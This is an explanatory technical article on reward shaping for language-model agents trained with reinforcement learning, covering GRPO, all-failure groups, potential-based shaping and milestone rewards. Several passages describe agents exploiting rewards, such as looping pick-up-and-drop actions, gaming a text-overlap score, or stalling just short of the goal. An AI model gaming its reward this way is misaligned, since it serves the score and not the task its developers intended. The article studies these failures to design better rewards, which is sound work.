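# Reward shaping for language-model agents: progress rewards, error penalties, step costs and terminal-only reward

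## How agents are trained on task success, and what shaping adds

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, for example by calling tools or clicking through a web shop. Developers now train these agents with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward so that the agent learns a task sooner, or learns it at all.

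The obvious reward for such agents is whether the whole task succeeded. It is easy to specify, but it arrives only once, at the end, and early in training it may almost never be positive. Shaping adds smaller rewards and penalties along the way. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that denser rewards can speed up learning, but they take expertise to design, and every added term gives the model another thing it can learn to exploit.

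### One shopping task

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts at a search page, types a query and gets a page of results. It then clicks a product, picks a colour, and may open the description and go back. The attempt ends when the agent clicks "Buy".

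A step is one action together with the environment's reply, and a rollout is a complete attempt, from instruction to end. The policy assigns probabilities to the possible next actions given what has happened so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which writes each action as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the model samples its tokens, two rollouts of the sneaker task can go quite differently, and training depends on that variety.

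The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the rollout:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1. With that setting, if the only reward comes at the end, every step in the rollout has the same return, whether or not it helped complete the task.

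### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

A terminal reward arrives only when the rollout ends, and terminal-only training uses no other reward. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. WebShop's reward also comes only at the end, but it is graded. The scoring rule counts how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the purchase meets, divides by the number requested, and multiplies by a factor that lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker instruction has four requirements: waterproofing, a soft sole, the colour and the price. A waterproof pair in the right colour for 75 dollars, but with hard soles, scores 3/4. This graded terminal reward gives partial credit, but Yao and colleagues count a task as a success only at a score of 1.

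Partial credit measures how good the final result was, but identifying which step made it good requires a reward at the step itself. The same subgoals can serve either purpose. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a text simulation of school science experiments, gives each task between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, to make rewards less rare, and the agent's score rises as it meets them. *QLASS* (2025), a method for guiding an agent's search step by step, uses the same environment but gives every step before the last a reward of zero and counts the subgoals towards the final reward, which makes them a form of partial credit.

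A shaped reward is the task reward plus added terms. In general form:

reward at a step = environment reward + progress reward − error penalty − step cost

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this form in *From History to State*, with the step cost included in the error penalty. A program with no language model in it tracks which objects the agent has found and which options it has selected. The program rewards actions that advance the current subgoal and penalizes invalid, repeated or out-of-order ones.

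For example, suppose a designer gives 0.1 for selecting the right colour and subtracts 0.05 for each repeated search and 0.01 for each step. An agent that selects the colour, repeats one search and buys the wrong shoe at step six ends with 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. An agent that types the same query six times and runs out of steps ends with −0.25 − 0.06 = −0.31. A pass-or-fail reward would give both agents 0. Added terms like these can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this by basing the added reward only on changes in a score for how promising each state is.

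### The test environments

Much of the research on shaping uses a few benchmarks, including WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. ScienceWorld has 30 tasks on ten topics; in one of them the agent must wire a metal fork into a circuit to find out whether it conducts electricity. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of household chores in which the agent must find an object, sometimes heat, cool or clean it, and put it in the right place. It has six task types and 3,553 training tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent receives a reward only when it completes the task. Shridhar and colleagues also measure partial success. For "put a hot potato on the countertop", they count three conditions, and a cold potato on the countertop meets one of them.

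In TravelPlanner, the agent looks up flights, lodging, restaurants and attractions, then writes a multi-day itinerary that must respect a budget and other constraints. In tau-bench, the agent does customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks with a simulated customer, must follow the company's written policy, and passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) allows 50 steps in ALFWorld, while *R³L* (2026) allows 25. In ScienceWorld, *R³L* allows 30 steps, while the original experiments allowed 100. An ablation, which removes one component and keeps the rest of the set-up fixed, is more reliable than a ranking across papers.

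### From reward to policy update

Training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce the actions in successful example rollouts. The starting point matters a lot. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured 4.1% success on ALFWorld for an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14.8% for an untrained 7-billion-parameter one. A 4-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples reached 59.5% in familiar rooms before reinforcement learning and 76.4% after.

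The reinforcement learning stage commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For an agent it works like this:

1. The current policy attempts one task several times. These rollouts form a group.
2. The scoring rule gives each rollout a reward.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
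4. The update raises the probability of every action in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage.

Further terms keep the policy from moving too far in one update. The group mean replaces the second network that older methods trained to predict returns. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Agent rollouts are long and take a lot of compute, so groups of eight are common. For example, *Depth Before Breadth* uses 16 tasks per update with 8 rollouts each.

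If one of eight sneaker rollouts succeeds under pass-or-fail reward, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the advantage for m successes among K rollouts as √((K−m)/m) for a success and −√(m/(K−m)) for a failure. When successes are rare, each one that occurs therefore has a large effect on the policy.

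### Why rare success starves learning

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the group mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards from that task contribute nothing to the update. If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability (1−p)⁸. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups contain only failures, and at 20%, about 17% do. Likewise, at a 99% success rate, about 92% of groups contain only successes, and their rewards contribute nothing either.

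| Success rate | Only failures | Only successes | Mixed, hence informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | under 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 66.3% | under 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | under 0.1% | 57.0% |
| 20% | 16.8% | under 0.1% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to choose the range between 20% and 80% success for full-strength GRPO. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) identifies the success rate below which most groups carry no gradient, which is about 8% for eight rollouts. In its experiments, the share of groups with no gradient peaked at 85% during training.

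An average success rate makes the situation look better than it is, because tasks differ in difficulty. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model in the experiments of Yang, Cai and colleagues solved 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks overall. If that rate held for every task, 72% of groups would contain only failures. But it solved none of the tasks that involve two objects, and an uneven spread always pushes the share of all-failure groups above what the average implies. In one of their training runs with this model, 92.0% of comparison groups at epoch 10 contained no reward, and 43.6% still contained none at epoch 150. (That run also compared single steps taken from the same situation, so its groups are not quite those of the table.)

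The problem is worst on long tasks. Yang, Cai and colleagues analyze a task in which the agent must make the right move H times in a row. If it gets each move right with probability ε, its success rate is ε^H. With a 50% chance at each of ten moves, the success rate is about 0.1%, and a fixed policy needs on average at least 128 groups of eight attempts to succeed once.

The few informative groups are also noisy. At 1% success, about 97% of the mixed groups contain exactly one success, so the update reinforces a single rollout, including any actions that did not help it succeed. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes in the group.

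*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because a poor model will produce more all-failure groups whatever the cause of its weakness.

The zero gradient comes from GRPO's subtraction of the group mean, not from pass-or-fail reward itself. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that with a fixed reference, where each failure counts as −1 regardless of the rest of the group, an all-failure group still pushes the policy in the right direction on average. The average push is proportional to the success rate, so it is small when success is rare. *DAPO* (2025) instead discards groups that give no gradient and keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures.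 This restores the size of the update, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training towards tasks of middling difficulty and leaves the hard ones without a signal.

### Two separate problems

Designers add shaping terms to solve two problems, and the evidence for a given term often bears on only one of them.

One problem is the shortage of informative groups, in which some rollouts succeed and others fail, so that they can be compared. The shortage depends on the success rate and the group size, and it nearly disappears at the success rates in the middle of the table. SFT can remove much of it before shaping is added. Xie and colleagues reached 59.5% success with examples alone, and at that rate only about 2% of groups of eight would all succeed or all fail if all tasks were equally hard. Where the shortage remains, any reward that ranks the failures sensibly can help, and partial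 credit may be enough.

Failed rollouts usually differ from one another. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight rollouts on a programming problem. Four used up their token budget without ever running code, a fifth was cut off after one failed call, and three ran code up to the limit but built on a wrong formulation. GRPO gave all eight an advantage of zero. But giving failures different scores is not enough by itself. When Yang, Cai and colleagues added random scores to all-failure groups, the agent finished at 83.6% on ALFWorld, below the 86.7% it reached with no added scores. It reached 92.2% when the scores credited each step that led to a page or room description new to that rollout.

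The other problem is credit assignment, which means working out which steps helped and which hurt. Suppose the agent buys the right sneakers after a pointless detour through three product descriptions. GRPO with a terminal reward raises the probability of the detour as much as that of the correct choice of colour. This error tends to average out over many rollouts, because such detours also occur in failures, but longer tasks need more rollouts. The problem persists even at a 50% success rate, when nearly every group is informative. Partial credit does not solve it, because a score of 0.75 applies equally to every step.

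A reward at each step can address credit assignment if the update treats the steps separately. Xie and colleagues compute a separate return for every step, so an action is credited only for what follows it. *DeepSeekMath* did something similar with a learned score for each reasoning step, which beat a single score at the end on two mathematics benchmarks, though this result is only suggestive for agents. If an implementation adds all the progress rewards into one total per rollout, the total can distinguish between rollouts in a group where all of them fail, but every step within a rollout still gets the same advantage. The success rate at which a gain appears can help identify which problem a term has solved. If the term helps only where the agent almost always fails, it has probably supplied missing contrast between rollouts. A gain at middling success rates is more likely to come from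 better credit for individual steps.

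## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Long before anyone trained language-model agents, researchers found that added rewards can mislead an agent. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent earned a reward for heading towards the goal and lost nothing for heading away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of this in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a similar example from football, in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball may touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

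Klassen illustrates the fault with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do so forever. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because going forward and back then loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

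### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a language-model agent it includes the instruction, the history so far and whatever the environment keeps track of. A potential function Φ gives each state a number that says how promising it is. Potential-based shaping adds the following reward to a step from state s to state s′:

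F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under the theorem, a policy is optimal with this added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Φ can be any function of the state, including a bad guess.

The reason is that the added rewards cancel when one sums them. Over a rollout of three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, they come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

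Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For a rollout of T steps:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If the final potential Φ(s_T) is zero, shaping therefore changes the return of every rollout from that start by the same amount. Likewise, shaping changes the return from step t onwards from Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). In any given state, the return for every action changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

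As Klassen points out, this holds for any policy, not only the optimal one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. It also holds when Φ uses information that the agent cannot see, such as a hidden answer key, because the terms cancel in every rollout.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping*, which trace the main result back to work by Porteus in 1975, point out that the converse relies on an assumption about the task's dynamics, so other added rewards can be harmless in some tasks. For example, if the right purchase earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, a one-off bonus of 0.01 for opening the product description will rarely change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*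 (2022) works out the full set of changes that are harmless in a given task. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to be harmless even when the designer doesn't know the task's dynamics.

### Picking up and dropping an object

In one ALFWorld task, an agent gets a reward of 1 for putting a hot potato on the countertop. If a designer adds 0.1 each time the agent picks up the potato, an agent that picks it up and drops it 20 times earns 2.0 in 40 steps, twice the reward for doing the task.

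Now let Φ be 0.1 while the agent holds the potato and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The shaping reward is +0.1 for picking up the potato and −0.1 for dropping it, so repeating the loop adds no net reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, states the general property that no cycle through a sequence of states yields a net gain from the shaping.

Giving the bonus only for the first pick-up also stops the farming. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time bonus can still change which rollouts earn more. An agent that picks up the potato and then fails keeps its 0.1, while an agent that fails without touching the potato gets nothing. The designer would have to take the 0.1 back at the end to restore the guarantee.

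### The final state must have potential zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that potential-based shaping can change the best policy when terminal states have nonzero potential. In its example, an agent chooses between two moves, each of which ends the task. One leads to a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, the other to a state with reward 100 and potential 10. The starting state has potential 0. With γ = 1, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to choose the move with reward 0. Shaping reverses the ranking of the two moves for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

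An earlier remedy was to give no shaping reward on the last step. Grześ explains that this only moves the problem back one step, because the agent keeps the potential of the state before the last. The last step has to cancel all the shaping reward collected so far, which it does if the final state's potential is zero. In the sneaker task, let Φ be the share of the four requirements that the agent's current selection meets, again with γ = 1. An agent that buys the hard-soled pair collects 0.75 along the way and loses it when it clicks "Buy", for a total of 0. An agent that buys the right pair collects 1 along the way, then receives 1 for success and loses 1 in potential on the last step. Its total is 1, as it would be without shaping, but it receives the reward earlier.

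The potential must be zero wherever a rollout stops, including at a step limit. If one rollout runs out of steps in a state that another only passes through, the potential is set to zero for the first rollout and keeps its ordinary value for the second. A non-zero final potential is harmless only if every rollout ends with the same one, as in Klassen's row of positions, where the single goal has a potential of 9. The condition matters for agent tasks because they can end in a pass, a wrong purchase or a timeout.

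*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates the condition and adds that the potential may change during training without breaking the guarantee. Other papers omit the condition. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a progress function for robot tasks and use it as the potential, but their invariance theorem puts no requirement on the final state. If a failed attempt can end at half progress, their reward gives that attempt partial credit.

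### Why correct shaping cancels under GRPO

GRPO compares complete rollouts of the same task, which all begin in the same state. Correct potential-based shaping changes each rollout's total reward by the same constant, −Φ(s₀). The group mean shifts by the same constant and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. In the earlier example of one success among eight rollouts, the advantages remain 2.65 and −0.38. If all eight rollouts fail, the advantages remain zero.

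If an added reward changes the advantages of whole rollouts from the same start, it is not potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

The potential can matter when each step gets its own return. The return from step t is then Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), and Φ acts as a baseline, meaning a reference value that depends on the state but not on the action taken there. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The update multiplies each return by the gradient of the log-probability of the action, and for any state these gradients average to zero:

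Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Multiplying the sum by Φ(s) still gives zero, but a baseline can change the noise. The best choice of Φ is close to the expected return from each state, because Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) then measures how much better or worse the return was than expected.

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time from a page of search results and 80% of the time from the right product page, and the potential Φ equals these rates. In one rollout it clicks the right product, picks the wrong colour and fails. The click gets a return of −0.3 and the colour choice gets −0.8, so the mistake gets the larger penalty. Without the potential, both would get 0. Averaged over many rollouts, the click gets 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5.

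The example also shows that when every rollout in a group fails, correct shaping does not favour the ones that got further. A step taken from a promising state gets a lower return than one taken from a hopeless state, because more potential is lost when the rollout fails. If the procedure compares only steps taken from the same state, the potential cancels again.

Wiewiora reached much the same conclusion for Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. He compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but whose table entries for each state s start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules, because adding the same number to every action in a state does not change their order. The potential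 therefore acts as an initial estimate of each state's value. GRPO keeps no such table and computes one advantage per rollout, so it has no state estimates for the potential to initialize.

These results concern sums of rewards, so the added rewards may no longer cancel if an implementation standardizes each step's reward separately. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) rewarded agents for improving their predictions of the next observation. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy, so it could shift a rollout's total by at most 0.1. But the theorem did not apply, because the accuracy depended on the policy's own predictions. GRPO also standardized the step rewards before summing them. In groups where every rollout failed, dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the factor of 0.1. The ALFWorld runs ended with near-perfect predictions and almost no completed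 tasks. Removing only the division restored success to the level of training without the prediction reward.

### A final potential above zero is partial credit

Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, train agents on long computing tasks in which a hidden answer key scores the agent's files after every step. The score Φ runs from 0 to 1, and the total reward is:

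R = (1 if the rollout passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

The final potential is kept because setting it to zero would again give every rollout in an all-failure group the same reward. The final scores differed within each of 24 groups of eight failed rollouts, so every group could contribute to training.

Any passing rollout earns 1.25 and any failing one at most 0.25, so every success scores higher than every failure. But a policy produces both, and one that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. If a policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end almost complete, it averages about 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.35. Another policy passes 25% of the time, but its failures leave nothing usable, so it averages about 0.31. Hu and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That limit is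 useful, but a 20-point gap is large on tasks where agents pass 10% of the time.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims the full guarantee that the best policy is unchanged, but its reward does not meet the condition. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and (1 − α) plus α times a reasoning-quality score for a correct one. The proof treats the score as a potential and sums its differences to get the score of the complete answer. That score is the final potential, which would have to be zero for the guarantee to hold, and it is not. With α = 0.2, a model that is always right with reasoning scores near 0 earns about 0.8, less than the 0.9 or so earned by a model that is right 90% of the time with scores near 1. The added term may well favour better reasoning, but it does so by changing the objective. If it had satisfied the theorem, it would have had no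 effect on the GRPO training for which the paper proposes it.

A potential can also depend on time. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, have a language model split a maze task into K ordered subgoals and use

Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k)

where t is the number of steps taken so far, T is the step limit and k is the number of the current subgoal. The potential sinks as time passes and recovers when the agent reaches the next subgoal. At the start t is 0, so Φ is 0 as well. The final potential is not zero, however, although Gu and colleagues state that their shaping preserves the optimal policy. With γ = 1, a success after H steps loses H/(TK) in total, exactly as if each step had cost 1/(TK). A rollout that times out at subgoal k loses 1/k.

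With a limit of 100 steps and four subgoals, a success after 20 steps loses 0.05 and one after 60 steps loses 0.15. A timeout at the first subgoal loses 1, and a timeout at the third loses 0.33. The formula combines a step cost with partial credit for failures. Gu and colleagues prove that shorter successes earn more and present this as an advantage. This preference probably does little harm in their mazes, because their γ is below 1 and already favours short routes.

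### Do all weightings of partial credit share one optimum?

In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that three different weightings of their terminal reward all "preserve the same optimal policy". They train agents on TravelPlanner with a reward made of five parts, each between 0 and 1: the share of commonsense constraints met, the share of the user's explicit constraints met, a bonus for meeting every commonsense constraint, a bonus for meeting every explicit constraint, and a bonus for a full pass. The weightings range from using all five parts to using only the full-pass bonus. A plan in the wrong format scores 0.

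The claim is correct for an agent that can always find a passing plan, because every query has at least one feasible plan and a full pass earns the maximum reward under each set of weights. It does not hold for the agents that need training, because they are not certain to succeed.

With all weights at 1, a safe policy that always produces a near miss (a plan that meets every commonsense constraint and four of five explicit ones) earns 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8. A risky policy passes fully half of the time and otherwise produces a plan in the wrong format, so it earns 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

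| Parts that count | Full pass | Sure near miss | 50% chance of a full pass | Success rate at which the risky policy breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 56% |
| The three bonuses | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Full pass only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

With all five parts, the policy that never completes a task scores higher than the other policy. The other two sets of weights reverse this ranking. Zhu and colleagues judge their agents by the rate of full passes, so their measured results do not depend on the claim. But two rewards that share the same perfect policy can still rank imperfect policies differently, and a model of limited ability may only have imperfect ones to choose from.

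### Fixed penalties and step costs

A fixed penalty for errors is generally not potential-based. If an agent in WebShop types an invalid command and the page does not change, a potential-based reward with γ = 1 is 0 because the state is the same, whereas an error penalty might subtract 0.05. If the state included an error count, Φ could be set to −0.05 times that count. But the final potential would have to be zero, so the last step would add back every penalty.

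Penalties can change which policy is best if later rewards don't cancel them. Suppose success earns 1, each wrong guess loses 0.05, and a task needs an unfamiliar command. Trying to find the command takes three wrong guesses on average and leads to success 10% of the time, so trying earns 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 on average. Giving up immediately earns 0, so it is the better policy, whereas trying would be better under a pass-or-fail reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses rewards that include penalties for stagnation, so it does not guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged.

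Step costs fail for the same reason. Two rollouts can start and end in the same states and differ only in length, and potential-based shaping with γ = 1 must give both the same total. A cost of 0.01 per step subtracts more from the longer one. Adding the step count to the state does not help, because the zero final potential would again cancel the whole cost. Designers usually want this difference because it favors shorter rollouts, but it trades success against length. At 0.01 per step, 15 extra steps outweigh a gain of 10 percentage points in success.

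### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares policies by their expected return and does not cover how quickly training finds a good one. Ng and colleagues tested their method in a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the total reward still to come. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Both potentials help because they approximate the expected return.

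A poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when Q-learning's initial estimates are too low, it can need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. In environments without randomness, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time. Shaping has the same effect as setting those estimates, so it carries the same risk. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) finds that shaping has no benefit by its measure of how efficiently random exploration leads to better policies. The measure depends only on the returns of policies, and correct shaping leaves these unchanged when the first and last potentials are zero. This suggests that any gain in speed comes from better estimates inside the learner.

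Two rewards with the same optimal policy can still produce different agents after finite training, such as 500 updates. In the two simplest mazes tested by Gu and colleagues, every method found the same shortest routes, of 13 and 20 steps, but the shaped version found them in fewer iterations. In a harder maze, the shaped version succeeded 68% of the time after 2,000 iterations, compared with 24% for the same algorithm without shaping. These agents were small networks trained on recorded data, not language models, so the results are weak evidence of how much shaping would help GRPO.

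The telescoping sum preserves the ranking of all policies from a given starting state, including the approximate policies that language-model training works with. It does not ensure that updates from a few sampled rollouts will move the model towards better policies. The proof also does not cover limits on the size of each update or division by the group's standard deviation.

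## Progress rewards for intermediate subgoals

To reward progress, a designer needs a number for how far the agent has got. In ALFWorld, a program can check whether the agent is holding an object the task requires, such as a potato. Progress is harder to measure when the agent is fixing a bug or searching documents, because nobody has listed the useful steps in advance. Designers have used hand-written milestones, automatic checks against a hidden list of subgoals, progress functions written by a language model, and models that estimate how much each step contributed.

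### Hand-written milestones

Here the designer specifies conditions and a program checks which of them hold. *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents that answer questions with search tools. A rollout gets −1 if a program cannot parse all of its tool calls, 0 if only the final answer cannot be parsed, and 1 if everything can. Correct formatting adds 0.1. A further score from 0 to 1, for how well the answer matches the reference, is added only if the parsing score is 1, so a good answer cannot make up for broken tool calls. Each rollout receives a single total that gives partial credit in stages.

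The answer score shows how such measures fail. Su and colleagues started from BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts in sequences of one to four words. An exact match of fewer than four words scores below 1, which encourages the agent to pad a correct short answer, so they changed the weights for short answers. On long answers, models learned to exploit the overlap score, so they added a language model that checks for invented facts and counted overlap only if the answer passed.

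A designer who rewards milestones must also decide whether a later one counts if the agent missed an earlier one. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) count successes only up to the first failure. They train on mathematics problems, not agent tasks, but the rule applies wherever subgoals build on each other. A separate language model turns a worked solution into four subproblems of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. The model in training answers all four in one response, and a checker marks each answer 1 or 0. Marks of (1,1,0,1) become (1,1,0,0), because the model should not earn credit for a later answer after failing an earlier step. GRPO then compares the rollouts separately at each of the four positions. Without the rule, the average score on five benchmarks fell from 44.2 to 41.9.

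Under this rule, a model that gets the third subproblem wrong earns no reward for solving the fourth, even though the fourth is the original problem. If another rollout in the group solved all four, the correct final answer even gets a negative advantage. The damage is limited because half of the rollouts contain only the original problem and earn an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Jiang and colleagues also warn that one ambiguous subproblem blocks credit for everything after it. In agent tasks, a fixed list of subgoals can also penalize a sensible order that its designer did not think of, such as checking the price of the sneakers before choosing the colour.

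### The net change in verified subgoals

A graph of prerequisites avoids this last problem by fixing the order only where it matters. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses such graphs to train agents that look through a series of images. Each image disappears when the agent moves on, so the agent has to save what it will need later. A task might have five subgoals: read the word on the first image, save it, read the word on the second image, retrieve the saved word, and say which image contains the word in the instruction. After every action, a program checks the subgoals against a graph that the agent cannot see. A subgoal counts as verified only if its evidence is valid and all its prerequisites hold. This extends the unbroken-prefix rule to tasks with branches.

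Progress Φ is the share of subgoals verified so far. The reward for step t is:

rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ − eₜ/N

Here N is the number of subgoals, and eₜ is 1 if the action breaks the protocol, fails a check or gives a wrong or unsupported answer, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for one error therefore equals the reward for one subgoal. During training, Φ also includes partial credit for memory searches, so a search that returns one of two necessary records gets half the credit for a subgoal.

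An agent that completes one subgoal per step, except for a failed tool call at step three, earns 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.8 in total. If an agent damages the saved word, it loses the credit for that subgoal and for every verified subgoal that depends on it. Repairing the record restores the credit, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle. Over a whole rollout the rewards add up to:

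R = Φ_T − Φ₀ − (number of errors)/N

An alternative is to give the agent the current level Φₜ as reward at every step. A subgoal verified at step two of ten would then add 0.2 to the total reward nine times. Suppose two agents each verify the first four subgoals in four steps. One answers correctly at step five, which ends the task, while the other makes no errors but never answers and runs to the ten-step limit.

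| | Total when paid for the change | Total when paid for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly at step 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Never answers | 0.8 | 6.8 |

Under the level reward, the agent does best by stopping just short of the goal, and this can happen even if finishing does not end the rollout early. Chen and colleagues compare an agent that verifies everything but the answer at the first step, then waits, with one that makes steady progress and finishes on the last step. With five subgoals and ten steps, the level reward gives 8.0 to the agent that waits and 5.5 to the one that finishes. They also prove that a reward that depends only on progress before and after a step sums to zero over any loop if and only if it equals the change in some function of progress.

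Rewarding the change in progress also limits the harm from a faulty checker. If the checker wrongly marks one of five subgoals as complete from step two to step ten, the agent gains 0.2 when rewarded for the change in progress, but 1.8 when rewarded for its level of progress at every step.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions with a 3-billion-parameter model. An attempt succeeded only if the agent gave the right answer and verified every subgoal. On 500 tasks, the success rate was 25.8% with the change reward and 22.6% with the level reward, a gap of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6). On 200 other tasks, the rates were 15.5% and 12.0%. The prerequisites mattered less. Success on the 500 tasks was 25.2% without any of them and 24.6% with a random graph. It was lowest, at 23.4%, when only the answer lost its prerequisites. Oddly, removing one set of prerequisites did more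 harm than removing them all, but differences of a point or two between these runs may be noise.

Because failed rollouts keep their final progress, this reward is partial credit and the theorem on potential-based shaping does not protect it. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which α is the answer's share of the subgoals:

success rate ≥ 1 − (1 − average reward)/α

With five subgoals, α is 0.2, and an average reward of 0.9 means the agent succeeds at least 50% of the time. An agent can average 0.8 without ever succeeding, by always completing everything except the answer.

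The method also needs a list of the necessary evidence for every task. Chen and colleagues can supply one because they build their tasks from annotated images using templates, but most real tasks don't come with such a list.

### Progress functions written by a language model

A language model can write the measure of progress instead. Zhang, Gao and colleagues give GPT-4o a description of a robot's state variables and its task. GPT-4o returns a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the current subtask, and a function that turns the state into a progress score. Both functions are program code, so training needs no further calls to the language model. The score serves as the potential, and the robot receives a bonus for success.

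When Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the score itself as the reward at each step, the total reward kept rising during training, while the success rate rose and then fell. The level reward in the image tasks has the same fault, though the agents here were small robot controllers.

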